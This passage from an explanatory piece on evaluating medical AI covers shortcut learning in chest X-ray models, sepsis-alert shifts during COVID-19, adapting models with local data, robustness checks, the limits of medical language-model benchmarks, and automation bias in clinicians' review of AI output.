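Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. A rule that ranked images by hospital alone, placing every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, had an AUROC of 0.861. The reported figures imply that in nearly three-quarters of the pairs behind that AUROC, the ill patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so the rule ranked them correctly.

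A neural network can easily pick up this rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. Training on a single hospital would not remove the problem, because a network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatients from its emergency patients without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients.

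To test whether the network exploited these differences, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. When 5% of patients at each site had pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 on internal images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% had it at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUROC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUROC fell to 0.641. The shortcut raised the internal score, but how much it harmed performance in Indiana is less certain because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

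The original network had an AUROC of 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its performance at either of those hospitals. Most of the apparent loss came from an inflated internal figure, which pooled the images from both. An evaluator who had calculated the AUROC within each hospital would have noticed this before any external test.

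Some shortcuts exist in every hospital, and external validation won't expose them. Zech and colleagues point out that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube used to treat it. A model that detects tubes could score well everywhere and still miss patients who have not yet been treated.

### Sudden shifts and feedback

Shifts over time can happen slowly, as when a population ages, or within a few weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) followed the first Epic Sepsis Model through the arrival of COVID-19. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first cases to 21% three weeks after. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

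Part of the increase in the share of patients with an alert came from a 35% fall in the number of inpatients after hospitals cancelled planned operations. If the number of daily alerts had stayed at 953, the share would still have risen to 14%. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, to 1,363. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of the additional alerts may have been correct, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They note that even correct alerts add to the staff's workload, and that hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, which needs different treatment from a viral infection.

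The model itself can also cause a shift. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* warns that introducing an algorithm may change practice, and therefore the data. Suppose that the system in the worked example predicts cardiac arrests. It flags 170 patients, of whom 80 would have an arrest without treatment, and it misses another 20. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 40 of the 80 arrests, which makes the system appear less accurate because those 40 alerts now look like false alarms. The positive predictive value appears to be 24% (40 of 170 flagged patients) instead of 47%, and sensitivity appears to be 67% (40 of 60 recorded arrests) instead of 80%.

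Retraining on those records could be dangerous, because the new model would learn that the flagged patients have half their former risk, which is true only while staff keep responding to alerts. If it stopped flagging them, the arrests would return. The bias can also run the other way, as the previous section described for sepsis alerts. To interpret later results, a hospital needs a record of which patients were flagged and how staff responded, and results from a silent trial before launch for comparison.

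### Adapting a model with local data

Retraining on local patients is the usual response to a shift in the data, but there are several ways to do it. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared five strategies using 216,536 intensive care stays from one Swiss hospital, one American hospital and a group of American hospitals. The task was to predict sepsis six hours ahead.

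The databases differed a great deal, even after the researchers converted them to a common format. Between any two of them, 18 to 29 of the 48 measurements had significantly different averages, variances, minimums and maximums. The Swiss hospital's database differed most from the others. Some differences probably came from record-keeping. For example, one type of white blood cell ranged from 0 to 100% in one database and from 0 to 10% in the others.

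The researchers trained three types of neural network on one database and moved them to another, with between 5% and 100% of the new site's training data. They called up to 8,000 stays a small amount of local data, 8,000 to 32,000 medium, and anything above that large. Transfer learning, one of the five strategies, had two versions, which appear separately here:

| Strategy | What it requires | Result |
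|---|---|---|
| Use the outside model unchanged | The model | AUROC of 0.60 to 0.69 |
| Fine-tune its last layers | The model and local data | Consistently poor |
| Retrain all its layers | The model and local data | Best with small local data |
| Train a new model locally | Local data | Best precision with large local data |
| Domain adaptation, which trains on both sites and pushes the network to represent their patients alike | Outside and local data | Best with medium local data |
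| Fusion, which pools both sites' data | Outside and local data | Second with small local data; highest AUROC with large |

The most surprising result is the poor performance of fine-tuning, which was the standard method in earlier research. In this study, fine-tuning meant updating only the last layers and freezing the rest. A plausible explanation is that the early layers, which process the raw measurements, most needed to change. If a hospital records a blood test on a different scale, frozen layers will still process it as if it were on the old scale, and the last layers may be unable to recover the lost information. Tranchellini and colleagues did not test this explanation or try other forms of fine-tuning.

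The ranking is less useful to a small hospital than it may seem. About 5% of the stays involved sepsis, so 8,000 stays contain roughly 400 cases. The Swiss hospital never reached the large category, so the categories partly compare different hospitals. Very small samples are a poor basis for a new model. One type of network trained from scratch on about 1,200 Swiss stays had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.68 or 0.69 for the same type brought in unchanged from America. Models trained from scratch on all the local data reached 0.70 to 0.77 across the three sites, which is still modest.

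Local data without outcomes may not help much in adapting a model. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) used some of the same adaptation techniques to prepare models for later years at one American hospital. They gave the models data on up to 1,500 recent patients, but not the patients' outcomes. The adapted models did no better overall than ordinary ones. The techniques did help in the study by Tranchellini and colleagues, where the local data included outcomes. The studies differ in other ways too, but a hospital should probably not count on adapting a model until it knows which of its patients developed the condition.

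### Checking robustness before use

An evaluator can look for many of these failures in advance. The pass marks below refer to the minimum performance the maker claims in the intended purpose, such as the 97% sensitivity in the British regulator's retinopathy example.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses | A reasonable pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Reliance on one hospital's patients or habits | Hospitals unlike those in the test | Every site meets the minimum |
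| Period | Gradual changes in patients, care and records | Sudden changes after the test | The latest period meets the minimum, with no steady decline |
| Device | Reliance on one scanner or analyser | Devices missing from the test | Every device named in the intended purpose meets the minimum |
| Subgroup | Failures that an average conceals | Groups that the records don't identify | The worst-served group meets the minimum |
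| Missing and corrupted inputs | Reliance on a single measurement; undetected data errors | Faults that nobody simulated | The system meets the minimum or gives no score |
| Reworded prompts | Advice that depends on phrasing | Advice that is always wrong | No rewording changes the clinical advice |
| Inputs outside the intended purpose | Answers to cases the system should decline | Unsuitable cases that look ordinary | The system declines nearly all of them and still accepts eligible patients |
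| Refusal when unsure | Errors that come with low confidence | Confident errors | Errors fall, and staff can handle the refused cases |

To check a model by site, the evaluator fixes the model and its threshold, then reports results for each hospital separately. It helps to choose hospitals that differ. Campagner, Agnello and colleagues (2025), in *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained sepsis models in one Italian emergency department and tested them on five outside groups of patients that varied in ward, definition of sepsis and equipment. AUROCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 in internal testing and from 0.75 to 0.95 in the outside groups.

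To test whether a model will fail in a new year, developers can train it on patients from earlier years and test it on the most recent ones. Guo and colleagues trained models on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied them to patients from 2017 to 2019. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.090, for sepsis. In a hypothetical 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the 2008–2010 model would miss one more case than expected. Training on all patients from 2008 to 2016 recovered some of the loss. A random split of all the years would have hidden the problem, because the model would have trained on patients from the same years as the test patients.

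A model's performance may fall between two periods for reasons other than the passage of time. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, found that a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had an AUROC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The second set covered a later period, but the two periods overlapped by more than ten months. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends documenting known changes in the population, medical practice and equipment. To help interpret a drop like this, an evaluator could then compare patients from just before and just after each change.

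Comparing a model's results by device can mislead when a hospital uses different machines for different patients, as at Mount Sinai. If the model does worse on images from a portable scanner, the reason may be that those patients are too ill to leave their beds. Examining some patients on both machines would show whether the machine is the cause, but a second X-ray means extra radiation, so testers may have to use a test object instead.

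Subgroup results matter because poor performance in a small group has little effect on the average. A system that detects 74 of 90 ill patients in one group and 6 of 10 in another has an overall sensitivity of 80%, but only 60% in the smaller group. With ten patients, that 60% is very uncertain, so the evaluator may need to recruit more patients from the smaller group before deciding whether the system passes.

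To test how a model handles missing inputs, the evaluator deletes one measurement at a time, then combinations that go missing together in practice, such as everything from one laboratory machine. In the study by Campagner and colleagues, an analyser at a hospital in Milan did not report the models' most informative measurement, so the researchers estimated it from the other blood results. This was a realistic test, but only six patients in the Milan group had sepsis, so a single case would change the sensitivity by 17 percentage points. Deleting values at random is too easy a test because doctors order some tests only when they are worried. The absence of a result can therefore be informative, and it means something different in a hospital that tests everyone.

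Corrupted inputs are common, and the same study appears to contain some. One measure of red blood cells averaged 48 in Palermo's intensive care unit and about 15 everywhere else, probably because the laboratory used a different unit. A second measure averaged 66 in Milan, twice the usual figure, with a spread so large that at least one entry must have been badly wrong. An evaluator can test how software handles such errors by deliberately changing units, moving decimal points or blurring images. The software should reject impossible values, but plausible errors are harder to catch because software cannot detect that a believable potassium result belongs to another patient.

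Language models need to be tested for whether rewording a question changes their answer. The evaluator writes several versions of each question, with typing errors, everyday terms or a different order of facts, and a clinician confirms that they all mean the same. The set should also include small changes that ought to alter the answer, such as adding that the patient is pregnant, because otherwise a model that gives everyone the same advice would pass.

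To test how a system handles inputs outside its intended purpose, the evaluator submits cases it should decline, such as a child's scan to a system for adults. Roschewitz and colleagues' comparisons use batches of images, so they can show that a clinic's images have changed but not whether the model should read a particular patient's scan. That decision requires a check on each input. One technique draws a boundary around the training cases and treats anything outside it as unfamiliar. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* considers this technique for detecting changes in a whole population. If the boundary is too tight, the system will reject scans from eligible patients with unusual anatomy, who may be most in need of a diagnosis.

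Abstentions also need careful counting. Campagner and colleagues set their models to abstain unless confidence exceeded 75%, and also tested a simple rule that could abstain. Their internal test included about 21 patients with sepsis. The rule detected 17, abstained on 3 and missed 1. Its sensitivity is 94% if the abstentions are excluded and 81% if they count as misses. The fairer figure depends on what happens to the three patients. If a doctor examines them promptly, abstaining was much safer than a wrong answer. Confidence is also least reliable after a shift in the data, because it comes from the same model that misclassified the patient.

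### Robustness specifications

Few developers of large medical models run checks like these. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, looked at more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. About 31% had no robustness assessment. For a third, the evidence of robustness was consistent results across several datasets, which is weak evidence when nobody knows how different the datasets are. Only about 10% had been tested on data from an outside site.

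A foundation model has too many possible uses for anyone to test them all. Xian and colleagues therefore propose writing a robustness specification for each task, setting out what is likely to degrade the model and which aspect of its performance must hold up. One example is a pharmacy chatbot for over-the-counter medicines. Its specification covers conversations of up to 12 turns, missing patient information, drug interactions, dosage limits, typing errors, requests for prescription drugs and questions about drugs that don't exist. The other example, an assistant that drafts reports on MRI scans, must handle scanners from the four leading manufacturers, common image faults and pictures that aren't MRI scans.

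A common technical test instead allows any change to the input within a fixed distance, such as a set number of characters. Distance is a poor guide to clinical meaning. Changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" adds one character and could kill the patient, while rewriting a whole sentence may leave its clinical meaning intact. Xian and colleagues would still use distance-based tests where the changes overlap with realistic errors, and deliberate attacks need separate tests.

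The proposal is a sensible way to decide what to test, but its two examples only list situations, without error limits or results. "Partly missing patient information" could mean an unknown postcode or an unknown kidney disease, and a maker could test either one and claim to have covered it. The situations also need testing together, because a chatbot that passed each check separately could still recommend a dangerous drug if a customer misspelled its name in the twelfth turn of a conversation and never mentioned the kidney disease that makes it dangerous.

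## What does a medical language model's benchmark score say about its safety in care?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or cases with a scoring rule. A high score is good evidence that a language model has medical knowledge, but weak evidence that patients will be safe when they or their doctors use it. A low score is often more informative, because a model that gets a clear, complete question wrong is unlikely to do better with a patient who leaves out important details.

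### How medical benchmarks work

The oldest type of benchmark is modelled on medical licensing exams. MedQA, for example, contains multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing exam. Each question describes a patient in a paragraph, and a program checks the model's choice against an answer key. The pass mark is about 60%.

Questions about local rules can also be scored against an answer key. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian medical practice, such as which medicines the government subsidises and for whom. Models can decline to answer, so confident mistakes can be counted separately from declined questions.

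Most medical conversations have no single correct reply, so HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each of the benchmark's 5,000 conversations, with positive points for what a good reply should include and negative points for what it should not. A language model checks each reply against the criteria, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum available.

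Suppose a man types that his chest has felt tight for an hour. The rubric might give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 8 for asking about other symptoms, 7 for explaining the possible causes and 5 for using plain language. A reply that does everything except mention the ambulance earns 20 of the 30 points, or 67%.

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) notes that only 14% of HealthBench's criteria apply to more than one conversation, so each new case needs its own rubric. A successor, HealthBench Professional, adds physician-adjudicated rubrics and deliberately difficult cases.

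Amazon's PatientAgentBench replaces the fixed conversation with a simulated patient. One language model plays a patient with a medical record, a problem and a personality. The model under test plays an assistant that can book appointments, request prescriptions and use 13 other tools. It can read the record but has to ask the patient about the problem. Two language models score the conversation from 1 to 5 on clinical safety, triage (deciding how urgently the patient needs care) and four other aspects, using 102 criteria. A score of 3 is a pass.

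In some agent tests, the model does not interact with a patient. In MedAgentBench, it receives written instructions from physicians, such as to order a medicine in a simulated hospital record, and is scored on whether it completes the task.

| Type of test | Example | Grader | A leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination questions | MedQA | Answer key | Close to 100% |
| Local rules | AusClinBench | Answer key | 92.7%, GPT-6 Astra Pro, September 2026 |
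| Rubrics | HealthBench | Language model using physicians' criteria | 60%, o3, May 2025 |
| Simulated patient and tools | PatientAgentBench | Two language models using clinicians' criteria | 4.25 out of 5, Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 |

The HealthBench score dates from the benchmark's release, and newer models probably do better. MedQA can no longer distinguish between the best models, but PatientAgentBench still can. Vatanparvar and colleagues found triage pass rates from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. A common failure was booking the requested appointment without checking whether the patient's symptoms were urgent. These results do not include GPT-6 Astra.

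### The Oxford study of people using language models

A model can help patients only if they give it the relevant information and understand its reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Participants read a medical scenario as if it were happening to them, then said what might be wrong and what they would do. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema.

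Three doctors agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

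| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the groups with a language model, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Choosing the right level of care matters more for safety than identifying the condition, even though the fall in correct identification, from 94.9% to under 34.5%, is more striking. Someone who calls an ambulance for bleeding around the brain does not need to know the condition's name. The difference between the models and their users was much smaller for level of care, partly because the models alone chose the wrong level in more than two-fifths of cases.

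Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. When participants described the symptoms in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when they had the full scenario. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so they had little success in telling correct suggestions from wrong ones.

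Bean and colleagues also read a random sample of 30 conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only 7 of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

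The study ran in autumn 2024, and there appears to be no published repeat with newer models. Newer models might reduce the losses if they could ask better questions or suggest fewer wrong conditions. More medical knowledge alone would not help much, since the 2024 models already recognised nearly every scenario when they had the full text. The participants were also acting, and someone with a real headache may describe it more fully or be too frightened to read the reply carefully.

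Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The researchers scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. Across scenarios, the simulated users' results only weakly predicted real people's choice of care and did not predict how often people identified a relevant condition. This is a reason for caution about PatientAgentBench, although its simulated patients are more varied and some are confused or play down their symptoms.

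### What the questions leave out

A benchmark can also miss the situations in which errors do the most harm. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,707 questions from six public benchmarks of consumer health advice, including HealthBench. GPT-5.2 classified the questions, and two physicians checked a sample of 80 and judged 97% of the labels reasonable.

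About 5.5% of the questions dealt with managing a chronic disease, whereas chronic conditions account for 39% of visits to American doctors' offices. Preventive care made up 2.7% of questions and 23% of visits. Patients increasingly ask chatbots to explain their medical records, but only 0.6% of the questions included text copied from a record.

Only 73 questions mentioned suicidal thoughts. A model that mishandled all of them would still score 99.6% if it answered everything else correctly. Of those 73 questions, 62 were posts from an online medical forum, and only 9 came from the newer benchmarks based on chatbot conversations and data from wearable devices. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) adds some evidence on psychiatric emergencies, but it covers only single exchanges, and a person may not mention suicide until several messages into a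 conversation about something else.

The comparison with office visits is imperfect because people may ask a chatbot different things than they ask a doctor. The classification also relies on what the questions say, so a question from a 75-year-old who does not mention their age may count as an ordinary adult's. This could partly explain why only 4.6% of the questions concerned older adults. Rajkomar and colleagues, who work at Apple, claim only that the benchmarks provide almost no evidence about the neglected topics, not that models perform worse on them.

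Benchmark cases also tend to set out neatly the information that a doctor would have to get from the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history agreed with the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Much of the skill in diagnosis therefore lies in getting the right information from the patient.

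Researchers disagree about how much a test's format can distort its result. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) evaluated ChatGPT Health, a consumer product from OpenAI. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), they found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and more care than necessary in 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home. In borderline cases, the odds of a change in its advice were nearly 12 times as high when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care. The confidence interval was wide, from 3.7 to 36.6.

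In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the evaluation made the product answer A, B, C or D and prevented it from asking questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. They partly repeated the evaluation with five leading models and 17 scenarios, and blamed the format for the failures. Their sample is small, and they did not test ChatGPT Health itself. But if they are right, a benchmark can make a model look more dangerous than it is in use, whereas the Oxford scenarios made models look more helpful.

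Medical rules also differ by country, so an American exam would not reveal the country-specific errors found in Epstein's Australian test. Accuracy on that test ranged from 51.5% to 92.7%. Some wrong answers about the care of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people gave the rule for the general population, an older rule or another country's rule. On five questions where the Australian guideline makes no recommendation, 82% of the models' answers gave one anyway.

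Finally, a public benchmark's questions and answers may leak into the training data of later models, which can then recall an answer without being able to work it out. Epstein keeps 112 of his 142 questions secret for this reason. The models scored 68.3% on the public questions and 72.0% on the secret ones, so there is no sign of a leak so far, although the public questions may be harder.

### Average performance and rare severe errors

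Even a benchmark with realistic cases can mislead if it reports only an average. PatientAgentBench combines its six scores into a weighted average:

overall score = (2.0 × safety + 1.6 × workflow + 1.4 × triage + 1.4 × helpfulness + 1.0 × task completion + 0.9 × conversation) ÷ 8.3

If an assistant fails to give a suicidal patient a crisis line, its safety score for that conversation is automatically 1. If it scored 5 on everything else, its overall score would still be 4.04 ((2 + 31.5) ÷ 8.3), which is higher than the average of six of the ten models. Vatanparvar and colleagues warn against using the overall score as a safety check and report each score separately. Claude Opus 4.8 passed on safety in 98% of the 1,200 conversations and failed in about 24. The leading models rarely got the worst scores, and when they did, the main cause was missing crisis resources. The benchmark deliberately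 includes many complicated cases, so the failure rate among ordinary patients could be lower.

The best evidence on severe errors in real hospital cases comes from *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), which collected the records of 539 inpatients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 of them and agreed on a diagnosis. Ten models from late 2025 then diagnosed the same patients from the notes, test results and scans. Three language models graded these diagnoses, and those recorded by the hospital's own doctors, against the specialists' conclusions.

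On average, every model scored higher for patient safety than the ward diagnoses, with scores of 2.98 to 3.50 out of 5 compared with 2.54. But depending on the model, 10% to 18% of answers had a low safety rating, which the grading instructions associate with probable serious harm. The rate for ward diagnoses was 22%.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Bassett and colleagues describe them as the share of answers with a safety score of 2 or less, but their table uses a composite score that includes diagnostic accuracy. The language-model graders were also about one point stricter than the human specialists. After the researchers adjusted for this difference, fewer than 3% of answers from any model or from the ward scored below the cut-off. They also made the cut-off stricter, so the adjustment explains only part of the decrease.

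Some of the supposedly dangerous answers may have been right. The most senior specialists re-examined 20 cases in which the models and the original specialists disagreed most. Nine of the ten models did better than the original specialists when judged against the senior specialists' conclusions. However, the senior specialists could see the models' diagnoses, which may have influenced them, and 20 cases chosen for disagreement are weak evidence about the other 280.

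The comparison with the ward probably favours the models. The models worked from records that researchers had assembled after discharge, and the study excluded patients who had not had the essential tests. A doctor on a busy ward may have had to record a diagnosis before all the results arrived. Ward notes also often lacked a list of alternative diagnoses, which lowered the ward's composite score. However, the ward also came last on diagnosis and safety.

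The models also had help from radiologists' written reports. When a technical error made those reports unreadable, most models scored lower even though they still had the scans. The two Claude models returned a diagnosis for only about 65% of patients, mainly because they accepted no more than 100 images. The scores exclude the missing answers, but a hospital would have to find another way to diagnose those patients.

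A model with a better average score could still leave patients worse off if its errors were harder to catch. A study of past records does not include the way doctors on a ward can revise a diagnosis as the patient's condition changes. It also can't show whether a doctor would have noticed the model's mistake and rejected its advice.

Some newer benchmarks measure harm directly. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) used 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated how much each possible action would help or harm the patient. The 31 models tested made severely harmful recommendations in up to 22.2% of cases, and about three-quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test. The best models were still safer than generalist physicians.

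In NOHARM, models' safety correlated with their scores on existing benchmarks at 0.61 to 0.64. Squaring those correlations gives about 0.4, so the benchmark scores account for roughly 40% of the variation in safety between models. A hospital that chose a model by these scores would do better than if it chose at random, but it could easily miss the safest one.

*MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026) goes further in grading severity, on a scale from awkward wording to false reassurance in an emergency. So far it consists of 44 invented cases reviewed by one doctor and makes no claims about how models perform, so it is mainly useful as a template.

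### Who grades the answers

Developers often compare models by showing people two answers and asking which is better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether clinicians' preferences identify the safer model. More than 736 clinicians from at least 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 models, without knowing which model had written which answer. They also rated answers for harmlessness and accuracy from −2 to +2, with a negative rating meaning a clinically significant problem.

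GPT-OSS-120B, the model clinicians preferred most, received negative harmlessness ratings 18.0% of the time, compared with 5.0% for DeepSeek-Chat, the third most preferred. The models did not all answer the same questions, so some of that difference may come from harder cases.

The stronger evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician both chose an answer and rated the pair. The preferred answer was rated no better on harmlessness in 46% of these, and worse in only 4%. The 46% includes pairs of equally safe answers, where it makes sense to choose the clearer one. Even so, clinicians' choices often contained no information about safety.

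Elhassan and colleagues found that length, clarity and completeness predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. They call the first three surface features, but the label doesn't entirely fit completeness, since an answer that omits a warning is also unsafe. The influence of length is more worrying. Clinicians tended to prefer longer answers, yet about half of the accuracy ratings for long answers were negative, compared with 24% for short ones. Difficult questions may need longer answers, so length itself may not cause the errors.

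The overall ranking also did not show large differences between specialties. Almost 90% of answers about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) had a significant problem, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology. Only models that could read images, including older ones such as GPT-4o, answered the electrocardiogram questions.

A model can have a pleasant manner but poor clinical skill. In *MentalHospital* (2026), which simulates psychiatric consultations, human experts scored 37 percentage points higher on objective measures than the strongest specialised medical model. But the best language models scored higher than the experts on expressed empathy, at 2.16 versus 1.22.

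Language models are cheaper graders than clinicians, but they may miss the same errors as the models they grade. A grader that cannot recognise a drug interaction will not penalise another model for missing it. In PatientAgentBench, the two graders were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which also finished first and second. Their rankings do not prove favouritism, because both are strong models and the graders were not shown which model had taken part in each conversation. Bassett and colleagues found no sign that their three graders favoured their own answers.

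Human graders are also an imperfect standard. In the South African study, the language models' safety scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the specialists' scores. A second group of specialists, which graded just 30 cases, had a correlation of only 0.29 with the first group's scores. For PatientAgentBench, eight clinicians scored 75 conversations, and the language models' scores were within one point of the clinicians' average in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the aspect scored. The clinicians agreed with one another about as well. But a one-point difference can change the result, because a 2 is a fail and a 3 is a pass.

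An answer key avoids the need for a grader but can be wrong. Epstein wrote all the Australian answers himself, without independent review, and later corrected one that did not match the current guideline.

### Evidence from working clinics

The best evidence for medical language models comes from their use in practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that checked their notes and decisions during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

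AI Consult used GPT-4o, one of the three models that had failed to help the public in the Oxford study. The two studies differ in many ways, but their users are a likely reason for the different results. A clinician has already examined the patient, knows which details matter, and can usually recognise a poor suggestion. A model with a given MedQA score can therefore be useful to clinicians but ineffective for the public.

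The Kenyan result has limits. The reviewers judged errors from the clinical records, and the tool also prompted clinicians to write better notes, so some of the improvement may be in the records rather than the care. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, carried out the study with Penda. The study is still stronger evidence about care than any benchmark, because clinicians used the tool with real patients.

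Studies of chatbots that talk to patients directly are at an earlier stage. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) took place in a primary care clinic, but a feasibility study mainly tests whether a system can be used there and is usually too small to show whether it improves patient outcomes.

### What a low score can rule out

Supporters of benchmarks can reply that nobody could run a clinical study on every new model. A developer may release several in a year, and each may be out of date before a trial finishes. The Oxford study needed almost 1,300 people to test three models, while a benchmark can compare dozens on identical questions within days. In the South African study, GPT-5 Mini diagnosed a case for about two cents, while Bassett and colleagues put the cost of a specialist panel at $2 to $40.

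A poor benchmark score can be a good reason to reject a model. In the Australian test, Llama 4 Maverick gave a confident wrong answer to 47.8% of questions, compared with 6.6% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. A clinic doesn't need a trial to decide against relying on Llama 4 Maverick's memory of Australian rules. Epstein proposes that regulators set a minimum score on local rules for any model inside a clinical product, and also test the product itself. The FDA has raised the related idea of a competency assessment for medical AI.

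However, a failing score applies only to the model as tested. When Epstein gave the models each question together with the text of the relevant rule, 684 of the 791 failures disappeared. A product that reliably looks up the current rule could therefore be safe even if its model fails when answering from memory, and a regulator that banned the model would be blocking a safe product.

The pass mark is also a matter of judgement. Epstein raised his from 90% to 95% after seeing early results, arguing that an error rate of one in ten is too high for decisions about subsidies and vaccines. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 92.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, so 142 questions are too few to show whether the model meets either standard.

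A model that passes a benchmark still needs testing with the people who will use it. The Oxford Internet Institute compares this user testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines. Drug developers use cheap laboratory tests to discard most candidates, but they do not treat a good result as evidence that a drug is safe for patients.

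## Does a clinician who checks the output make an unreliable system safe?

A clinician's review usually makes a system safer, but how much depends on the conditions of the review. Clinicians catch some of the software's mistakes and accept others. They also sometimes abandon a correct judgement because the software's output contradicts it.

The argument for relying on review is that doctors can catch most of a tool's errors. Suppose a note-writing tool makes a serious error in 1% of notes, and doctors correct nine out of ten of those errors before signing. Only one note in 1,000 then enters the record with a serious error. A doctor in the room can also respond to situations that no test set covered.

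Reviewers will catch nine out of ten errors only if they have the time, information and skill to notice them, and the authority to overrule the software. A doctor who signs a draft note straight after the consultation has the information, because she heard the patient mention the penicillin allergy, but a colleague who reads the note a month later lacks that information. A nurse with too many patients may have the whole record available but no time to open it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research which found that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to check.

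Even where the rules let clinicians overrule an AI, agreeing with it may seem less risky. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Allan Tucker points out that a clinician who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend the decision.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. Researchers usually measure it by giving clinicians advice that the researchers know is wrong.

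In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to put 50 mammograms into the standard categories for breast images, a study reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system but had been chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy was 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among the moderately experienced and 46% among the very experienced, a group of only five.

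Those falls probably overstate the effect in practice. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not compare these results with readings done without AI, so the radiologists might have misread some of the 12 mammograms anyway. The system was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

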